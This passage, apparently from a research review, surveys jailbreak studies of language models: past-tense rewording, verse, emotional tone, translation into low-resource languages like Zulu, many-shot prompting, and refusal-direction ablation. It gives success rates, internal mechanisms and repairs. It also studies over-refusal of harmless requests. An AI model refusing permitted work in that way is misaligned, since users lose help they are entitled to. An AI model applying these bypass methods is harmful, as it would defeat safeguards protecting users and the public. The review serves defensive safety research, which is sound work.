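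Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may refuse past-tense requests less often than future-tense ones because refusal datasets contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones. Models may also treat questions about the past as more benign because they sound like questions about history.

The control shows that refusals don't fail equally in every unfamiliar tense, but it doesn't show which of these two explanations is right, since both predict that the past tense works better. To check the first, someone would have to count the tenses in the developers' refusal data. The second has some support from o1, OpenAI's first family of reasoning models. In successful attacks, the summary of o1's reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but o1 often answered anyway because the question was historical. Both explanations may be true, because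 a model trained mostly on refusals of present-tense requests, and on helpful answers to many history questions, could easily learn to treat questions about the past as safe.

The researchers also suggest, without having measured it, that a model represents the past and present tenses differently, so training on one doesn't carry over to the other. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) provides some evidence that internal differences between similar wordings can affect refusal. It studies statements that a model refuses when the user asserts them, but not when the user first puts them as a question and then affirms them. Its researchers restored the internal difference between the two forms in 13 such cases, and the refusal returned in 12. They had selected these cases because the refusals differed, and the cases concern assertion rather than tense, so the result shows only that such a mechanism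 is possible.

For most models, past-tense requests succeeded almost every time on hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions, and consistently less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests on the last three subjects contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. They also noticed that the method sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event, and usually worked when the answer required only general knowledge.

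### Whether the past-tense question asks for the same thing

Either question about sourdough should get the user a usable recipe. But if the request is "Write a birthday poem for my sister," the past-tense version would be something like "How did people write birthday poems?", and a good answer wouldn't include a poem for the sister. Changing the tense preserves a request for knowledge much better than a request for a finished text. This may be another reason for the lower rates on harassment and disinformation, since people often want a model to write such material for them.

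The study partly guards against this problem because the judges compared each answer with the original request, so a general history lesson should fail. But judges may differ in how strictly they apply that test, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had doubts about the o1 results. With GPT-4 as the judge, 84% of the past-tense attacks on o1-mini and 78% of those on o1-preview counted as successful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the figure was 50% for both. The researchers also say that many of the answers would have been less useful to an attacker. Some explained in general terms how to write an article instead of supplying it, and others left out the detailed steps. They think o1's safety training made answers less informative more than it increased refusals.

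The 2% and 3% success rates of direct requests to the o1 models reflect both the models' training and a filter that OpenAI had put in front of them. The filter blocked an average of 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so it was evidently sensitive to tense too, although the researchers had not tried to get around it.

Two examples from OpenAI (2025), which tested its own models and Anthropic's in a joint exercise, show how much the past tense can change a request's meaning. The first request asked how to promote racism. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the past-tense version with a list of the kind found in history textbooks, including discriminatory laws, segregated schools and propaganda. OpenAI presents this as a failure, but a teacher could ask the same question, and much of the answer describes what governments did rather than what a reader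 could do. Only the second answer clearly gives the user what the original request asked for. That request was about how to hide a restaurant's poor hygiene from an inspector, and OpenAI's o4-mini answered the past-tense version with practical methods that would work just as well today.

A past-tense success rate therefore combines answers that carry out the original request with reasonable answers to a different question, in proportions that depend on the requests and the judge. But the reasonable answers can't explain the whole result. The Llama 3 70B judge's instructions require specific harmful details that address the original request, and it still gave a 65% success rate for GPT-4o.

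### Training on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They paired each of 394 past-tense versions of 50 behaviors with the same one-sentence refusal and mixed these with ordinary conversations. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed between runs. They tested the model on the other 50 behaviors and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless counterparts to the full set.

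| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

With 2% refusals, the model answered about a third as many harmful past-tense requests as before and wrongly refused three more of the 100 harmless ones. With 5%, the past-tense attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Going beyond 5% made the model no safer and much less helpful. Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%, both worse than the 2% version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

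The wording of the refusals may have contributed to the over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that models refuse more harmless requests when trained on stock refusal sentences than when trained on refusals that only give reasons. Adding a fixed polite phrase before the reasons also raised the rate of wrong refusals, even though the phrase itself contained no refusal. A model apparently learns to connect the repeated phrase with refusing. All 394 refusals in the past-tense experiment used the same sentence, so better-written refusals might have produced less over-refusal with the same amount of data.

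The over-refusal test also leaves out the harmless requests that this training is most likely to make a model refuse, because JailbreakBench's harmless counterparts are ordinary requests, not questions about history. A model could learn to refuse any question about how people did something dangerous in the past, including one from someone studying the First World War, and this test might not show it.

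Success on the 50 test behaviors shows that the repair carried over to new topics, but not that refusal generalizes to new wordings, because the training and test requests were in the same tense and GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten both in the same way. In the library example, developers could train the chatbot to refuse "How did the novel end?" for 50 novels and find that it refuses for 50 others, but they still wouldn't know what it does when a reader asks what happens on the last page. To find out, they would need to test it on a held-out distribution, a kind of wording that they kept out of both training and development. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give results for the repaired models only on present-tense and past-tense requests.

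Other results in their study suggest that defenses against one attack often don't protect against another. The HarmBench researchers had trained R2D2 specifically to resist optimized suffixes, but it answered 98% of the past-tense requests. GPT-4o resisted suffixes developed on another model better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was no better at resisting past-tense requests. As judged by Llama 3 70B, the suffixes worked on 1% of requests to GPT-4o and 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while rewording requests in the past tense worked on 65% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

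### Later models and other styles

Developers have known about the past-tense problem since 2024, so a later model may resist it because it was trained on this wording. OpenAI's August 2025 tests used 60 prohibited questions with about 20 variations of each. The past tense was the main weakness of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were otherwise generally robust. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. OpenAI gives no separate success rate for the past tense, and its staff found that the automatic judge made many errors, particularly for the Claude models. The results therefore support only a rough ranking of the models.

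Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested newer models on 60 requests about harms relevant to Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, exam cheating and election interference. They sent each version once. These are the shares of unsafe answers in English:

| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
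| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

The past tense still made a large difference in late 2025. These figures do not show that models had become worse since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53%, because the requests were different and the models answered many of them even in the present tense. Some requests, such as those about exam cheating, were milder than typical benchmark requests. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed a strict rubric and agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270 answers. All three models were safer in the future tense than in the present tense, whereas in the 2024 study the future tense made every model less safe than a direct request did. The 2024 study made 20 attempts per request, which probably explains part of the difference.

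Rewriting requests in verse has a similar effect on some companies' models and a small effect on others. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,200 harmful prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons with versions in verse, across 25 models. The verse versions raised the average attack success rate from 8.1% to 43.1%.

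| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.6%, and GPT-5 nano's rose only from 0.8% to 1.5%. Within the GPT-5 family, the larger models answered more of the verse requests. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand figurative language well enough to find the request in it. If so, some of their apparent safety comes from failing to understand the request, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64, and could disappear as small models improve. Sexual content had the smallest increase of the 12 hazard categories, from 11.9% to 36.5%, and was also comparatively resistant in the past-tense study.

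A change of tone can weaken refusals even when the request stays in plain prose. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 emotional and social styles and tested them on 16 models. On requests from HarmBench, the more natural of their two sets of rewordings raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 63.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 9.0% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini, and from 1.5% to 7.0% for Qwen2.5 72B.

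These rates seem to count a request as answered if any of the 11 styles worked. Averaged over the 16 models, the natural rewordings succeeded about 36% of the time, but no single style exceeded 13.8% on the same requests. The original wording averaged about 10%, so one change of tone has a much smaller effect than the headline rates suggest. Curious, fearful and compassionate requests succeeded most often, at 12% to 14%. Threatening and passive-aggressive ones succeeded less than 3% of the time, well below the original wording.

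Panda and Rai also tested a defense in which GPT-4.1 first restates each request in neutral language. This cut the rate for Llama 3.3 70B on the HarmBench requests from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for the original wording. The defense converts unusual wordings into the kind that refusal training already covers, without making the model's refusals more general. That can be enough in a product where the developer controls what reaches the model.

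*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, includes 440 harmful requests and 20 linguistic variations of them, but its makers tested only some of their 56 models on the variations because they had limited computing power. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies all 20 to newer models. GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the original requests and 26.1% when they were in slang. Its average across the variations was lower, at 13.4%, but some of the variations are ciphers, where a low rate may only mean that the model couldn't decode the request or that the judge couldn't decode the answer.

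### Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests how much over-refusal single words cause. The researchers took harmless prompts that models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points in eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. The result supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's idea that conspicuous words can trigger a refusal by themselves, though most refusals in most of the eight models evidently had other causes as well.

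*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusal also depends on the task. It places the same text in 12 kinds of task, such as replying to a message, picking out keywords and labeling parts of speech, and models refuse it in some tasks but not in others. Refusing to write a reply can be defensible, because the reply could repeat harmful material, but labeling the nouns and verbs in a text the user already has carries much less risk.

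*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* builds clusters of harmless paraphrases from 2,000 prompts in existing over-refusal benchmarks, with up to five paraphrases per prompt that passed automatic checks. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the resulting set, o3 refused 8.2%, and GPT-4o mini refused 3.8%. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of close paraphrases that had risky-looking words and 4.2% of those that looked safe.

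Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in consistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For each refusal, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and computed a score from differences in how the model processed the words. They counted a refusal as severely inconsistent if the score reached 0.75, which happened for 40.9% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's. The gap depends heavily on that threshold, since the two models' average scores were 0.737 and 0.670. The similarity test for paraphrases was also fairly loose, so some of the apparent contradictions may be reasonable responses to prompts that differ in meaning.

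## Translation into low-resource languages

Translation replaces every word of a request, but a model that can process both languages can still recover its meaning. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 still refuses harmful requests when they are translated. It refused most of them in Italian and Ukrainian, but not in Zulu.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

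The researchers used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench instructions into 12 languages, which they grouped by how much text and labeled data exist for each. They sent every version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, with the temperature at zero to minimize randomness. They then translated the answers back into English with Google Translate, and people labeled them. An answer counted as compliance if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one usable step toward it. A statement that the model didn't understand the language counted as a refusal. The remaining answers, such as nonsense and misreadings, counted as unclear.

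| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 79.04% | – | – |
| Any of four mid-resource languages | 21.92% | – | – |
| Any of four high-resource languages | 10.96% | – | – |

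The last three rows count a request as answered if GPT-4 complied in at least one of the four languages. Rates for individual languages ranged from 2.31% to 13.27% in the mid-resource group (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) and from 0.58% to 6.54% in the high-resource group (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi).

The same release of GPT-4 complied with only 0.19% of the requests when they were encoded in Base64. Base64 had worked far more often when Wei and colleagues tried it with other requests on an earlier version. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had since added protection against it. If so, that protection did not extend to Zulu, which safety training had probably also neglected.

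Yong and colleagues describe the failure as mismatched generalization. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, when it released GPT-4, that it had tested its safety measures mainly in English. But Yong and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, could not see GPT-4's training data, and they say their experiment shows how translation gets past the refusals but not why.

### The window between ignorance and refusal

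A translated request gets harmful help only if the model can understand it and write a usable answer, and then doesn't refuse. If a clear answer means one that either complies or refuses, the compliance rate is a product:

compliance rate = share of clear answers × share of clear answers that comply

For Zulu this is 70.2% × 75.6%, or 53.1%. For Hmong it is 33.5% × 86.2%, or 28.9%. The lower total for Hmong comes from GPT-4's poor command of the language rather than greater safety. When it did give a clear answer, it was more likely to comply in Hmong than in Zulu. For Guarani the product is 34.2% × 46.6%, and the second factor may be too low, because some of the "refusals" could be statements that the model didn't understand.

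In Zulu and Scots Gaelic, GPT-4 knew enough of the language to help with the requests, but its refusals were unreliable. In Hmong and Guarani, it often knew too little to help, and about two thirds of its answers in each language were unclear. It often just named the language or translated the request into English. Some answers repeated phrases or made no sense. Others explained a sensitive word without giving any instructions, or misread the request, for instance by taking "script" to mean the text of a play. In Italian, which it knew well, GPT-4 refused 99.23% of the requests.

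The window moves as models improve. If a later model gave clear answers to 90% of the Hmong requests and still complied in 86.2% of those answers, its overall compliance rate would be 77.6%, so learning more Hmong would have made it much less safe. Even inside the window, GPT-4's harmful answers were less detailed than those it gave to an English jailbreak prompt, presumably because it writes better in English.

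More recent models still handle some languages too poorly for translation to work as an attack. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each declare support for 187 languages, but in tests on 203 languages, models were much less reliable at replying in the requested language when it was low-resource. The attack may start to work in some of those languages as the models get better at them.

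### Ordinary speakers

Most people who write to a chatbot in Bengali do so because they speak Bengali. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, studied what such users would encounter, at about the same time as Yong and colleagues. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers put the requests to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, without any wording meant to defeat refusal. GPT-4 then rated English translations of the answers. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

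| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

ChatGPT gave unsafe answers most often in Bengali, at 28.25%, while GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 12.70%. Deng and colleagues report that Bengali has 285 million native speakers, but they call it low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The requests include questions about self-harm, where an unsafe answer endangers the person asking.

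Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues got similar results when they tested Bengali on the same release of GPT-4, although their headline figures for the model were 10.16% and 79% respectively. Yong and colleagues, who class Bengali as mid-resource, measured 13.27% with machine translation, while Deng and colleagues measured 12.70% with human translation and different requests. Much of the difference between the headline figures therefore seems to come from which languages the studies chose and how they counted successes. When Deng and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of their three low-resource languages worked, GPT-4's rate rose to 22.86%.

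### Does refusal look the same inside the model?

English refusal training evidently carries over to some languages, since GPT-4 refused nearly every harmful request in Italian. Research on the internal workings of open models helps explain why it carries over to Italian but not to Zulu.

At each of its layers, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. Each request x with activation h(x) then has a score along it:

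s(x) = h(x) · v

Removing the component along v from a model's activations makes the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding more of it makes the model refuse more. Papers call v either a refusal direction or a harmfulness direction.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction computed from English alone made several open models comply in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in nearly every case. Refusal in all these languages therefore depends on much the same internal feature.

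Yet the unmodified models complied with between 57% and 83% of the requests in Yoruba. This is compatible with a shared direction, because a model refuses only requests that score high enough. Suppose the library chatbot refuses any question that scores above 6. In English, requests for a novel's ending score about 9 and other questions about 3. In Welsh, the scores are 5 and 1. The chatbot then reveals endings to Welsh readers, although a threshold of 3 would separate the two kinds of question in Welsh.

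Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured it with a silhouette score, which is higher when the two clusters of requests are tighter and further apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. But the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so the score alone can't explain why refusals fail in some languages and not others.

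In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They then scored the requests along a direction computed from the high-resource languages. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages had lower scores overall, and it took a larger push along the direction to make the models refuse them.

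Both papers' measurements can be correct, since requests may not cluster cleanly overall and still fall in the right order along one line. For these models, Aziz and colleagues' account fits the evidence better. The models often detect that a request is harmful, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found limits to how far languages share a refusal direction. Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the rate to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Belarusian is close to Russian and behaved much like English throughout.

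Ivanova also computed directions from Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised the Belarusian rate from about 25% to 72%, so it evidently contained some of the same information as the English one. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have no reliable effect in any language is therefore slightly too strong. The Tajik direction is still much weaker than the English one, perhaps because the model rarely refuses in Tajik, which leaves few refusals to compute it from.

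Refusal training in English thus seems to generalize to another language to the extent that the model processes harmful requests the same way in both. This makes the Italian and Zulu results compatible, but the evidence comes from fairly small open models, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation on GPT-4. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines the same question in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks.

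### Repairs

The obvious fix is to train on refusals in more languages. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate safety examples in several languages, which avoids paying human translators, and then fine-tuned it on them. This lowered the average share of unsafe answers to ordinary users by about 6 percentage points. It also made the model less useful, a trade-off that Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found when they trained on past-tense refusals.

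*A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) describes experiments by Shen and colleagues in which safety training in high-resource languages improved a model's behavior, but training in low-resource languages had a negligible effect. This may be because a model that barely knows a language doesn't learn much from refusals written in it.

Aziz and colleagues adjust the model's activations without changing its parameters. They train a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then use 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to adjust it and set its threshold. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the software adds the shared direction to push the model toward refusing, and if it labels the request harmless, the software removes the direction. The table shows averages over the six low-resource languages, with the models' original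 performance in high-resource languages for comparison.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource, before | After | Harmless refused, low-resource, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

The method closes most of the gap for Gemma with almost no increase in over-refusal. Llama still refuses fewer than half of the harmful requests, and only 32.3% in Amharic. Without the examples in the target language, the method makes Llama worse than before, so the right threshold does not simply transfer from the other languages.

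The remaining failures have different causes in the two models. Of the harmful requests that still got through in Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94% harmless. In Qwen, it had labeled 68% of such requests harmful, but the push wasn't enough to produce a refusal. Better thresholds would help Gemma much more than Qwen. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the repair, as they can with an external filter.

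### Errors in translation and judging

Ivanova's figures count every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, much like the phrase search that gave misleading results in Nguyen and colleagues' translation test. If Yong and colleagues had counted this way, GPT-4's compliance rate in Hmong would have been 95.4% instead of 28.85%. For Belarusian, Ivanova also reports a stricter attack success rate of 16%, compared with a non-refusal rate of 24%. The 87.9% for Bashkir and 92.0% for Tajik are therefore best read as upper limits. Aziz and colleagues' figures need similar care, since a fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in harmful help.

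Bad translation can also make a model look safe. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) ran machine-translated conversations that approach a harmful request over several messages. The models gave fewer harmful answers in Xhosa and Zulu than in English, but more irrelevant and garbled ones. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 45.7% to 58.0% in Xhosa and from 49.1% to 61.7% in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the increase to better translation. However, human testers also raised the rate in English, where there was nothing to translate, from 72.7% to 88.1%. The testers' ability to adapt to each reply could therefore account for the whole increase in Xhosa and Zulu.

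The largest check on automatic judges is a joint test by AI safety institutes and government-mandated offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. A language model judged each answer first, and people then judged the same answers.

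The judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. Japanese and French are not low-resource languages, so plenty of training text does not guarantee a reliable judge. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases would miss many indirect refusals.

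Even an accurate translation can change whether a request is harmful. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that one request about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described a violation, because the copyright had expired in Canada. The institutes recommend adapting requests to each country, although this makes the languages harder to compare.

Other researchers have tried to reduce these errors. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares open-weight models' refusals in English and Somali, a native speaker checked a sample of the judge's labels. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed alternatives instead of using written answers. This keeps bad grammar from being mistaken for a safety failure, but it doesn't show what the model would write to a user.

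### Whether the gap has narrowed

Refusals in low-resource languages have probably improved in commercial models, at least for some African languages. Marx and Dunaiski sent single translated requests to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and labeled the answers by hand. Every model still did best in English, but only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the translated requests, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. GPT-4o stayed below 10% in Zulu, whereas the 2023 release of GPT-4 had complied with 53% in an earlier study. The two studies used different requests, and Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 that machine translation handled best, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

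They contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, from Deng and colleagues. But the Swahili rate for plain translation was at most about 16.5%, because Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages averaged 14.92% and Bengali alone had 28.25%. The improvement in Swahili since 2023 is therefore much smaller than the comparison suggests.

*HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on medical benchmark questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, so it does not seem to have become safer in Zulu by refusing everything. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.

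In the government test, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. English did worse than other languages on privacy. The weakest results came from attempts to override the model's instructions, where at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Only Swahili and perhaps Telugu resemble Yong and colleagues' low-resource group, so the test provides little evidence about the lowest-resource languages.

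Refusal rates remain much lower in some low-resource languages than in English. Aziz and colleagues' 43.9% and Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik come from open models released in 2024, which people can still download and use. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in those languages. None of these later studies retested Hmong or Guarani, the two languages that GPT-4 handled worst in 2023. Newer models have presumably become more fluent in both.

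Developers' own reports don't establish whether the newest models still fail in low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language. It pools the results for all seven, reporting harmless answers to 94.67% of requests through the developer interface without a system prompt and 99.53% on the claude.ai website. Pooling could also hide poor results in one language. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the model could give harmful answers to about 37% of requests in one language and none in the other six, and still score 94.67%.

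## Many-shot prompting: examples that outweigh refusal training

A many-shot prompt adds text before the request, whereas translation and rewording change the request itself and prefilling changes the start of the answer. The tester writes a long series of example dialogues, called shots, in which an assistant complies with requests that the model would normally refuse, then puts the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that five shots had no effect on how Anthropic's Claude 2.0 handled harmful requests, but that 256 shots consistently got past its refusals.

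### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with "milk", the model will usually continue with "lait", even without an instruction to translate. In its training text, lists that followed a pattern for many lines usually continued to follow it.

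The same ability can work against refusal. Suppose a reader sends the library chatbot one long message with 200 invented dialogues, each showing an assistant revealing how a novel ends, followed by a real question about how another novel ends. Refusal training makes the chatbot likely to refuse, but the 200 examples make it more likely to reveal the ending. As with prefilling, the invented answers affect the chatbot's prediction much as its own answers would.

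Before 2023, most models could not process a prompt this long. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), gives the typical context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) as about 4,000 tokens at the start of that year. By April 2024, some models could process a million tokens or more. Anil and colleagues note that longer context windows had seemed a harmless product update.

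### From 5 shots to 256

Anil and colleagues had a model without refusal training write the example answers. They shuffled the examples, formatted them as one conversation and added a final question. They ran separate tests with harmful requests in four categories, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and innocent questions that the model should answer without insulting the user. Claude 2.0 itself judged the answers to the harmful requests, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

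With 205 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of requests in one test. The rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had about 70,000 tokens. Only about 8 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and 256 shots raised that rate above 90%.

Some of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 shots, the attack success rate on Claude 2.0 was 31%. In HarmBench's published results, the best automated attack on this model had reached 2%.

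GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B followed similar trends, and with enough shots they gave the undesirable answer almost every time. But this comparison used only the personality questions, which a model can answer in one word. Agreeing with a statement typical of a psychopath doesn't help anyone do harm, so the result shows that the models all tend to copy the examples, but not that 128 shots would get dangerous instructions from all of them.

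The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request. For requests involving deception, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, while examples of discrimination alone failed. The model apparently picks up a general habit of complying from varied examples.

### The power law

A success rate reveals little while it is close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, which they could track even when the model almost never produced it. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, so a lower value means a more likely answer, and averaged it over many requests. With n shots, the average followed a power law:

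average of −log P(harmful answer | n shots) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how high the curve starts, the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept C and downward slope α.

If C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the value is 10 at one shot and 10 / √100 = 1 at 100 shots. If C doubles to 20, reaching 1 takes 400 shots, because 20 / √400 = 1. In general, when K is zero, reaching 1 takes C^(1/α) shots, so with α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs.

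The table compares this case with two possible repairs, one that doubles C and one that lowers α to 0.1. The percentages are the probabilities corresponding to each value.

| Shots | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 (0.005%) | 20.0 (under 0.001%) | 10.0 (0.005%) |
| 5 | 4.5 (1.1%) | 8.9 (0.01%) | 8.5 (0.02%) |
| 100 | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 6.3 (0.2%) |
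| 256 | 0.6 (54%) | 1.3 (29%) | 5.7 (0.3%) |
| 400 | 0.5 (61%) | 1.0 (37%) | 5.5 (0.4%) |

The first column shows how a smooth curve can look like a sudden failure. A tester who counts only successes would see almost none at 5 shots and would see more than half of attempts succeed at 256. The last column shows why α matters most. With α at 0.1, reaching a value of 1 would take ten billion shots.

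These percentages would be success rates only if exactly one answer counted as compliance and every request had the same probability. But a model can word a harmful answer in many ways, and any one long text has a tiny probability. For the harmful requests, the measured values were in the hundreds, which corresponds to a probability of almost zero, even though Claude 2.0 often gave some other harmful answer.

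Averaging logarithms also hides differences between requests. Suppose one model gives the bad answer to one yes-or-no question 90% of the time and to another 0.01% of the time. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.1 and 9.2, which average 4.7. A second model that gives the bad answer to both questions just under 1% of the time has the same average. Across the two questions, the first model gives the bad answer about 45% of the time and the second about 1%.

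Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They concluded that many-shot prompting probably works through general in-context learning, which would make the vulnerability hard to remove without also making the model worse at learning harmless tasks from examples.

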